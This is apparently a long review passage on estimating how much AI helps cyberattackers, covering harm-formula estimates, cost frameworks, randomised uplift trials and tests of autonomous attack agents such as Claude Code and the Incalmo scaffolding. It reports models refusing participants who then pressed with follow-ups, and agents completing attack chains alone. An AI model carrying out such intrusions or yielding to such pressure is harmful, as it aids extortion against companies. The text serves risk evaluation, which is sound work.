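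The number of attempts matters because harm can grow without anyone becoming more skilful. Suppose 100 actors each make ten attempts a year, succeed 4.5% of the time and cause $100,000 of damage with each success. The expected harm is about $4.5 million a year. If AI persuades 200 more equally skilled people to try, the expected harm triples to about $13.5 million.

The newcomers would probably succeed less often. If they succeed only 2% of the time, the harm still rises to about $8.5 million, but the average success rate across all attackers falls from 4.5% to 2.8%. Somebody who looked only at success rates would conclude that AI had made attackers less effective.

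Ratios can't measure uplift for attacks that nobody attempts today. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The number of such attempts without AI is presumably zero, and a ratio can't be calculated from a baseline of zero, so an analyst would have to estimate the number of new attacks directly, with no past rate as a guide. The same problem arises with novices who would never have tried an attack without a model, the group many people worry about.

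### The SaferAI study

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, led the study by Murray and colleagues and published it in December 2025. The study's nine scenarios range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state conducting espionage.

The scenario with the most detail involves gangs of about ten people who exploit flaws in internet-facing software and extort companies with 75 to 250 employees. For a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, the estimate is:

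10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The figure of ten gangs shows how much guesswork this involves. Murray and colleagues assumed that there are 700 affiliates in the world and that 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They multiplied the 200 by the proportions that attack companies this small (40%), that both steal and encrypt data (40%) and that get in through software flaws (29%). They considered anywhere from 1 to 40 gangs plausible, and from 75 to 500 attempts per gang.

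The damage figure includes about $650,000 for the victim's recovery but only $165,000 for the ransom, because 70% of victims are assumed to pay nothing. Harm is therefore a poor measure of what attackers earn. If AI helped gangs damage more systems but no more victims paid, harm would rise without any increase in the gangs' earnings.

The researchers estimated the effect of AI by asking experts what each number in the formula would be if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from two public tests. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them.

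Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Covering that one scenario took 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

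The study treats Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, running in the company's Codex programming agent, as the state of the art. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench problems that Anthropic gave it, and o3 found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. Much more capable models have since overtaken both. Even in 2025 the estimates were probably slightly out of date, because nobody had published BountyBench results for the newest models.

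### Uplift in seven scenarios out of nine

With those two systems, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for the amateur who sends deceptive e-mails, because the simulated experts thought that models were already good at researching recipients and personalizing messages to them. The number of attempts per actor was never the main cause of a change. The simulated experts thought that infrastructure and the fear of attracting police attention would limit the number of attempts.

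The estimates for small-company ransomware show how modest help at several steps can add up. The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values for five of the six steps they considered. It omits the sixth, getting the victim to pay (about 30% without AI and 34% with it), because the 0.064 above also excludes it.

| Step | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% |
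| Execution | 50% | 61% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% |

No step improves by more than about a fifth, but together these changes would multiply the chance of success by about 1.6. This figure is only an illustration, because the ranges around the values are very wide and lopsided, and Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying the most likely values isn't statistically sound.

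Target uplift was assessed by comparing scenarios that differed mainly in the size of the victim. The comparisons showed no clear sign that AI would help ransomware gangs move from small companies to large ones. For sabotage of energy suppliers, the estimates suggest that better models would draw more attackers towards large targets.

### Why the estimates fell for espionage and large companies

Estimated harm fell in the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. This may be partly true, since the operators of GTG-1002 had to check credentials that Claude had made up. But a spy agency can stop using a tool it finds unhelpful, so AI seems unlikely to make espionage less harmful for long.

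The rest of the fall comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10 gangs but could range from 1 to 40. The study's method approximates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, which gives 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference might repeat the most likely value of 10 but give a narrower, symmetric range of 5 to 15. The average then drops by about a quarter, to 10, even though the expert expected no change. If three numbers in the harm formula drop like this, their product falls by about 60%.

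Murray and colleagues report this problem. It also affected some of the other scenarios, but increases elsewhere in the formula outweighed it, so the seven rises may be too small.

### Human and simulated experts

Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for small-company ransomware, so that scenario allows a comparison. Their probabilities for the steps differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities, such as the number of gangs, by as much as 70%. Because the formula multiplies all the estimates together, the human experts' figures produced a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

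This doesn't show that the humans were right. One of them gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every test problem, regardless of difficulty. Nobody has records of attacks that could show whose estimates were closer. Eight of the nine scenarios had no human estimates of uplift at all, so the result for those is essentially one language model's estimate of how much language models help attackers.

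The human experts' arguments are perhaps more useful than their numbers. They disagreed about how many new gangs AI would create. Some thought it would create few, because a newcomer still has to find a gang that will take him. Others thought newcomers could use old leaked ransomware and work alone, particularly in countries where the police are weak. Their opponents replied that an unknown extortionist lacks the reputation that makes threats credible. The underlying disagreement is about whether technical skill or organisation is the scarcer kind of expertise, which a model's success on a programming test can't resolve.

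They also disagreed about lateral movement. Some argued that a model that can spend hours on trial and error could take over much of an intruder's work. Others replied that trial and error sets off alarms, and that a model would have to be very good to beat people who already do this for a living.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, that no safeguard stops the attacker, and that defenders don't respond. These assumptions raise the estimates, while the outdated models and the cautious simulated experts lower them. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

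### Which part of an attack does AI make cheaper?

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, take a different approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argue that the main danger is AI making slow, expensive or difficult stages of an attack much faster, cheaper or easier. For example, finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months. If a model does part of that work, people who could never have paid for that much expert time may be able to attempt the attack.

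They compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, chosen after studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks. For each kind, they identify the costly phases and test whether a model can reduce the time or expertise those phases need. They then combine the results into a score for how much the model changes the cost of attacking.

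Ten of Google's offensive security experts helped identify which phases take the most resources. For 13 famous attacks, including SolarWinds and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. Preparing the malicious software, called weaponisation in the framework, took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance took 19%, and installation, which means securing a lasting foothold, took 3%.

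These shares limit how much an attacker can save. If a phase accounts for a share *c* of the cost and AI makes it free, the same budget pays for 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) times as many attacks.

| Phase that becomes free | Share of the cost | Attacks for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 36% | 1.56 times as many |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 1.24 times as many |
| Both | 55% | 2.23 times as many |
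| Installation | 3% | 1.03 times as many |

Rodriguez and colleagues call any phase that takes at least 10% of the resources a bottleneck, whereas the bottleneck step in the harm formula is the one most likely to fail. A phase can take few resources and still be where most attackers fail. Installation takes an expert little time, but a novice who gets it wrong may lose access or alert the defenders, and extra time won't help him if he doesn't know what he did wrong.

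The shares also depend on whose costs one counts. The researchers valued a year of the expert's time at $500,000. Conti paid many of its staff $2,000 a month or less, at most about a twentieth of that rate. For a gang with cheap labour, cutting a month of work saves less money, and servers and bought access make up more of the total cost. None of the 13 attacks was a DDoS attack, so the shares can't be applied to botnets. For denial of service, Rodriguez and colleagues only list the difficulties, such as generating enough traffic, getting past defences and hiding the source.

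Asking about cost can reveal an effect that asking about success misses. A model that is no better than a paid service may still matter if it is much cheaper, because the attacker can afford more attempts. The uplift of 1.2 in the worked example above leaves out this effect, which would appear in the formula as volume uplift.

So far the framework is mainly a plan for measuring costs. When Rodriguez and colleagues tried it on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model that is long out of date, the model solved 11 of 50 challenges. They used the results to judge where costs might fall, but did not measure how much time or money a real attacker saved.

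### Why a test score isn't a measure of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers too often treat a model's success on a hard security problem as evidence of danger when no criminal needs to solve that problem. Assessing risk also requires estimating how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage would follow.

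In their view, whether attackers adopt a tool depends on whether it saves money, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy to use and helps them get past defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables people to attack who couldn't before.

They tried this on chatbots as advisers to attackers. They wrote 100 technical questions that an intruder might ask during an attack, worded them to look innocent, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered at least 90% of the questions. Claude and GPT-4 got slightly more than half right, and Gemini got a third right.

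Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate despite the models' willingness to help, because the help made known techniques somewhat quicker to learn but still required a user who knew what to ask. The test had no questions about initial access or lateral movement, two of the steps where an attacker is most likely to need help. All three models are also long out of date, and the result is weak evidence about agents, which don't depend on the user to ask the right question.

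Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example of the gap between ability and harm is phishing. Language models could write fluent deceptive e-mails from late 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a sharp fall that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. If losing free addresses reduced phishing that much, writing the e-mails was probably not the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda admit that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

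Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend that researchers compare a model's results with what attackers can do without AI and with the tools they already use. Swanda later joined the team behind the SaferAI study, which tries to connect test scores to harm as he and Lukošiūtė wanted. But the study assumes that every attacker uses AI fully, so it doesn't address adoption, which they had considered very important.

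The main argument against their view is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will find useful, so researchers should test as many as they can and treat the scores as an early warning, even if most warnings are false alarms. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that people who build defences have limited time and need some way to set priorities.

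Their priorities have held up fairly well. They wrote in early 2025 that automating the work ransomware gangs do after a break-in would be more worrying than chatbot advice, because it would save labour and let gangs attack more victims at once. Aurora's agents now do much of that work. But testing for that ability would have given useful warning before any gang adopted it, so the case also supports broad testing.

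## Trials that compare people with and without AI help

SaferAI's researchers asked experts and copies of a language model to guess how much AI would help an attacker. Other researchers have measured this by giving people a practice attack, letting only some of them use AI, and recording how far each person gets. They call these experiments human uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that the name is slightly misleading, because AI doesn't always improve people's results.

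### How a trial works

A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI. If people chose for themselves, those who chose AI might be more curious or better with computers, and researchers couldn't tell whether AI had made the difference. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups roughly equal at the start in ability, patience and other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure. A large difference in results then probably comes from the AI.

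The control group works without AI but usually has ordinary internet access. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and heard of some control groups that could consult human experts or use other software. A volunteer with only a browser has less help than a well-connected criminal, so a trial may overstate how much AI would add to what the criminal can already do.

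Keeping a control group away from AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, lists two reasons that apply equally to hacking: search engines now include AI features, and participants can use a chatbot at home. If a fifth of the control group cheats and gets the full benefit, a true uplift of 20 percentage points will look like 16. Some researchers lend participants restricted laptops, and some offer an amnesty at the end so that they can exclude the results of people who admit cheating. Excluding them can bias the comparison, because those who cheated may be the ones who were struggling.

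Researchers often sort participants into skill tiers before assigning them to groups, because a model might help beginners and do nothing for professionals, and an average across all participants would hide that difference. They also tend to split the attack into a series of tasks and score each one. If they recorded only whether people finished, someone who failed at the last step would count the same as someone who never started.

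### Early experiments at DFRLab and Meta

In June 2023 DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked four people to play online games that teach hacking, using either ChatGPT or a search engine. Three of the four had never written code. According to DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), ChatGPT helped beginners get working code and commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice when its answers were wrong. Four people are too few to measure how much ChatGPT helps, but their experience can show researchers what to look for.

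*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment that Meta ran with 62 employee volunteers before releasing its Llama 3 models. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on a capture-the-flag challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. The challenges had four phases: surveying the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining higher permissions.

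With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge. The novices said the model reduced their mental effort and made them feel they were learning faster. The experts were less impressed, and one found the model as bad at these challenges as they were.

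Comparing each person with themselves makes differences in ability between people matter less. But everyone in Meta's trial used the model in the second hour, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice in the first. On the other hand, the second hour sometimes overlapped with people's meetings, which would have made the model look worse. Wan and colleagues mention both problems, which they could have reduced by randomly choosing half the volunteers to use the model first.

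### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI's effect on less-skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to run it. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of them had AI tools. The trial was larger than most of its kind, since the median among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 participants.

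The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours to work, according to RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

RAND built three complete attack chains of different difficulty. The table shows the main estimates.

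| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge, compared with no AI | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated gains in completion from using AI were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

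The results for the harder chains are easy to misread, because a trial of a very difficult task can't detect AI help unless that help makes success fairly common. If 40 people try a chain and none completes it, the true success rate could still be about 7%, since 40 people with a 7% chance each would all fail about one time in 18. At that rate, an extortionist who attacks 200 companies a year would succeed against about 14 of them.

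Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that half, about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. An attacker using a model without safeguards would presumably get more help, though nobody knows how much.

### Why a gain of 18 points may be luck

A difference between people with and without AI help is usually called statistically significant if a difference at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when AI had no effect. Whether a difference meets this standard depends on its size and on how many people took part.

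As an illustration, suppose that each group contains 40 novices and that about 40% of them complete the chain. These are round numbers rather than RAND's own, though 157 people divided equally by two skill levels and by AI access would come to about 39 in each group. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is then:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 40 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.21

With a margin of error of 21 percentage points, a measured gain of 18 points would be compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. If AI made no difference, a gap of at least 18 points in either direction would still occur about one time in ten.

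The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker. The two groups' gains differ by 13 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 30 points because both gains are uncertain. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call this limited evidence of higher uplift among novices.

A bigger trial would help, but the number of people needed rises quickly. The next table uses the same assumed success rate and shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

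| True gain from AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 42 |
| 18 points | 116 |
| 10 points | 376 |
| 5 points | About 1,500 |

A trial needs four times as many participants to detect an effect half the size. A trial on the scale of RAND's would therefore usually detect a very large benefit to novices but miss a moderate one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers state how large an effect their study had enough participants to detect. Otherwise, people will take a headline about "no significant uplift" to mean that the researchers found no uplift.

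So RAND's result is good evidence that a 2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent intruders in a day. It does little to rule out a smaller effect, and RAND's best estimate was that the chatbot enabled an additional one in six beginners to complete a simple attack.

### Getting started and keeping going

Novices in RAND's trial gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve every step.

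The difference matters because real attacks tend to be longer than a practice challenge. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting past the first of four steps and a 90% chance at each of the others. He completes the chain about 36% of the time. If AI raises only the first chance to 75%, he completes it about 55% of the time. That multiplies his chances by 1.5, however many steps follow. Help that made him 10% likelier to succeed at every step would multiply his chances by 1.46 over four steps and by 3.8 over 14.

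A case study of one beginner is consistent with the idea that AI helps with onboarding. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed an undergraduate who used a framework of AI agents to attempt capture-the-flag challenges over almost a year. She had about six years' experience with computer systems but none with hacking. Early on, the framework mostly gave her an overview of the subject, a structure to work in and guidance on what to try. The study had no control group and the student was one of its two authors, so it can only suggest how AI helps beginners.

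Comparing second-question pass rates among only those who passed the first can also mislead about where AI helped. Random assignment makes the groups equal at the start, but not among those who reach the second question. Suppose each group has 100 novices. Without AI, 50 pass the first question, and 40 of them pass the second, a rate of 80%. With AI, 50 similar people pass the first question, along with 25 weaker ones. If AI gave no help with the second question, perhaps 40 of the stronger people and 10 of the weaker ones would pass it, a rate of 67%. The comparison would then make AI look harmful, and it could just as easily hide real help.

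The speed figures have a similar problem, because they include only people who completed a challenge. If AI helped some slow workers finish who would otherwise have given up, the ratio of 2.2 understates how much time it saved an individual. So few people finished that the ratio could also be due to chance.

### Script Kiddie Uplift

Che, Poveda and colleagues studied easier attacks in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, whose title uses a derogatory term for novice attackers. They designed eight tasks that a novice might realistically attempt, covering five ATT&CK tactics, and divided each into steps that experts had checked. They then compared novices who had code from mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet, across 38 participants and 101 attempts.

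The people with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. The models rarely refused to help, unlike in RAND's trial.

A second analysis, which treated each task as a small study of its own, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% that would mean no difference. Che and colleagues think that eight tasks were probably too few for a firm conclusion. The simple count of tasks also leaves some doubt, because if AI made no difference, one group or the other would still do better on at least seven of the eight tasks about 7% of the time.

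The two analyses are consistent. There is fairly good evidence that code helped these people with these eight tasks, but weaker evidence that it would help with eight different ones. An extra 0.88 of a step is progress, but it is of no use to an attacker who still doesn't reach the file.

Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers benefited more. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This looks like skill-levelling, in which a tool makes people's results more alike by helping the less able most.

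Part of that figure could be regression to the mean. Someone who does badly on one task may have been unlucky, and will probably do somewhat better on the next even without help. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, and luck accounted for half the variation in those scores, the weaker group should close about half the gap without any help. It would be better to rank people by a separate ability test given before the experiment.

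### Elite teams at Hack The Box

The largest set of figures comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a company that trains security professionals. The company compared how 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams did on 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI raised output by up to 1.4 times across all teams but by up to 4.1 times among elite teams, which seems to contradict skill-levelling. Weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in loops.

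Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that, in the same competition, AI teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was 3.2 times overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Weaker teams therefore gained the most in challenges solved, even though elite teams gained the most in speed.

The figure of 4.1 probably measures speed, since IT Brief New Zealand also reports that elite AI teams worked 312% faster, which is 4.1 times as fast. Top AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and top human teams 16%, so the best AI teams did not solve four times as many. A team that works four times as fast will soon finish the challenges it can solve, and then the extra speed is of little use. AI teams failed to solve three of the challenges.

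Hack The Box let teams choose whether to enter with AI agents instead of assigning them at random. Teams with agents had to be able to connect them to the competition's systems, which would discourage many beginners, so these teams may have done better even without AI. The elite comparison also includes few teams, because 5% of 120 is six.

The best human team also beat the best AI team, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. Human teams made up 89% of the field, so one of them would have won about nine times in ten even if AI had made no difference. Hack The Box sells training, so it benefits if customers believe that expertise still matters. That doesn't make it wrong, but a trial with random assignment would be more persuasive.

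### How the same help can favour beginners or experts

A model can produce both patterns even if it helps beginners and experts equally, in the sense that it multiplies everyone's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by the same number. If it tripled the odds, someone who succeeds three times for every seven failures would succeed nine times for every seven, and their success rate would rise from 30% to 56%. The table applies this tripling to two people and two tasks.

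| Person and task | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy task | 30% | 56% | 26 points |
| Expert, easy task | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| Novice, hard task | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Expert, hard task | 30% | 56% | 26 points |

The novice gains far more on the easy task, because the expert was going to succeed anyway, but the expert gains far more on the hard task, because the novice still lacks too much else. RAND's easiest chain resembles the first two rows, and its harder chains resemble the third. Hack The Box found that the advantage from AI peaked on medium-difficulty challenges, as this model would also predict if most teams rarely fail the easy ones and rarely solve the hard ones.

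Whether AI appears to help novices or experts more also depends on how the gain is measured. On the hard task, the novice's success rate nearly triples and the expert's nearly doubles, so the novice gains more as a ratio but less in percentage points. Unless there are a great many novices, percentage points are usually more informative for assessing the ransomware threat, because a very low success rate is still low after it triples.

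AI probably doesn't help everyone equally. Beginners benefit from explanations that experts don't need. Experts are better at noticing wrong answers and at stopping an agent that is making no progress, which may be why the weaker teams at Hack The Box lost time. Supervision matters more with agents than with chatbots, which is another reason Hack The Box's results may differ from RAND's.

### What a day in a laboratory leaves out

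A volunteer who gets stuck after three hours loses little by giving up, while a criminal who hopes for $400,000 may try again for weeks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends payments that give participants a similar level of motivation, but few research budgets could cover payments as large as a ransom. Low motivation could bias the result in either direction. Bored volunteers may not use the model properly, which would hide some of its value. But if part of the "onboarding" effect came from encouragement, a determined attacker would need that part less, and the trial could overstate how much the model helps them.

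Eight hours is also very little time to learn a skill. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A fair trial of this would have to give the control group six months too, and they would get better at hacking in that time. Nobody can predict whether the gap between the groups would widen or narrow. A trial that long would also be expensive, and more of the control group would end up using a chatbot.

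No one defends the practice targets. In RAND's trial no one was monitoring the network, so a participant who noisily tried every way in until one worked scored the same as one who went straight to the right one. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about stealth, and it provides none about extortion, money laundering or maintaining a botnet.

A few attack chains also can't represent every way into a company. An interviewee in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* warns that failing to find uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others. A real attacker can choose the route where AI helps most, but a trial participant has to take the one the researchers built. The uplift that matters may also be concentrated in a few unusual people. If AI turned three beginners in a hundred into capable extortionists and did nothing for the rest, the average uplift would be 3 percentage points, which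 none of these trials could have detected.

Some trials also test models on their own, which shows how much the human user limits the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared experts, unaided novices, novices with models, and models alone on biology problems solved on a computer. If a model does better alone than when a novice uses it, a trial of assisted novices will understate what a more skilful user could achieve with it.

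Finally, models change faster than researchers can run trials. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model refused far more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens during a trial, the first and last participants are effectively using different products. To repeat a trial with a new model, researchers must recruit new people, whereas they can rerun a test of the model alone without doing so. RAND finished collecting data in January 2026 and published in late May, when the chatbots in the trial were at least nine months old. Four weeks later, Sperisen and colleagues reported that a newer AI agent had solved all the trial's challenges with little human guidance.

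## Tests of agents that carry out the attack themselves

The volunteers in RAND's trial had to read the chatbot's answer, type in the commands and work out what had happened. An agent does these steps itself, so researchers can give it a goal and a computer and see how much of an attack it completes alone.

### What the user contributes

With an agent, the user's work comes mostly before and after the attack. He has to choose an aim and a victim, set up the agent, and notice if it has failed. This could narrow the gap between novices and experts. As an invented example, suppose an attack has ten steps, and a novice following a chatbot's advice gets each one right 80% of the time, while an expert gets each right 98% of the time. An agent that carried out all ten steps perfectly would leave the user only the three tasks above. The table assumes that novices and experts are each as reliable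 at those tasks as they are at the attack steps.

| User | Ten steps with a chatbot's advice | Three tasks with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 11% | 51% |
| Expert | 82% | 94% |

The expert is almost eight times as likely as the novice to succeed with the chatbot, but less than twice as likely with the agent. Real agents make mistakes, and a novice may succeed far less than 80% of the time at choosing a victim or spotting a failure. But the gap should shrink whenever the agent is better than the novice at the steps it takes over.

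In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, expects that experts will mainly get more done with agents, while junior practitioners will use them to fill gaps in their knowledge. People without security training would also hand over the planning and troubleshooting, so they may be able to do things they couldn't do before.

### RAND's retest

After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Almost none of the people in the trial had finished the harder chains in eight hours, even with a chatbot.

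The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Someone still had to monitor it, because programs sometimes stopped responding and the work stalled. Dealing with this takes some patience but hardly any security training. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges.

They are probably right, although no novices took part in the retest. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, whereas a beginner whose agent has produced nothing for twenty minutes doesn't know whether it is working, has hung, or is attacking a system with no weakness. The retest also used newer models and let them act instead of advise, so it can't show how much each change mattered. A trial that gave novices the new models both as advisers and as agents could separate the two effects.

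In one case, a model found and used the progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning that agents may exploit an earlier break-in that the victim hasn't fully cleaned up. It also means the time and cost of that run make the challenge look easier than it is.

The retest matters most for attacks with no ready-made tool. Novices used to depend on skilled programmers to write code that exploits a known flaw, but an agent can now write it on demand. If a free public tool already exists, the agent saves the novice only from having to find it and learn to use it.

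### The limits of puzzles

RAND used capture-the-flag challenges, and the best agents can now solve most challenges of this kind. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the share that models solved rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months, as well as Anthropic's figure of 93% for Opus 4.6 on Cybench. When SaferAI made its estimates, it treated a model that solved 55% of Cybench problems as the state of the art.

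Until April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own set of narrow tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks, which AISI expects to take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. AISI therefore warns in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its narrow tasks can barely measure the newest models.

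Competitions for people have the same problem. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, describe a beginners' contest whose organisers thought language models weren't much help. The researchers later built an agent that solved 20 of the contest's challenges in under ten minutes. At another competition, Insomni'hack, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. The other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a console, and deceiving the organisers in person.

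Even a hard puzzle leaves out much of what makes an intrusion difficult. It usually tests one skill at a time, and the player knows it has a solution, whereas a real intruder may spend a day on a server with no useful weakness. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons AISI began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing whole attacks.

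### When the scaffolding mattered more than the model

In 2025, models that did well on puzzles mostly failed when they attacked networks. For *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some based on real break-ins. One followed the 2017 theft from the credit agency Equifax, in which intruders exploited a known flaw in public web servers, found passwords there, and took data from 48 databases. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it captured at least one important machine or set of data.

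The best existing system, which gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4 a command line and instructions written with an expert's help, succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, the researchers' own scaffolding, the same model succeeded in 37. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

The existing systems made the model write every command itself. It pursued irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong, and had more trouble as the record of its earlier work grew. With the command-line system, the models that the researchers tried completed between 1% and 30% of the tasks a successful attack required. Incalmo instead let the model choose broad actions, such as infecting a particular machine, and passed them to specialised programs that carried them out reliably. Other software kept track of the network and the machines already captured. With this help, even Haiku 3.5, a small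 model, succeeded in most of the networks.

Much of the expertise was therefore in software that specialists had written in advance. They only had to write it once, though, and Singer and colleagues published the code so that defenders could test their own networks. Like a leaked ransomware program, good scaffolding can lower the skill that later users need.

Newer models seem to need less specialised scaffolding. CAI, an open-source system, made no progress in the initial tests by Singer and colleagues. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later ran a version of CAI with newer models on eight scenarios from the same benchmark, and it captured 67 of 164 flags, including all those in the small and medium-sized networks. CAI had probably improved too, so the newer models may not account for all of the gain. But RAND used Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent that Anthropic didn't design for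 attacks.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of AI risks, concluded that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long attacks without people. The report mentioned agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of their progress and couldn't recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end to end cyberattacks without humans*. By April a model had completed a long attack on a simulated network, though not yet reliably.

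### The Last Ones

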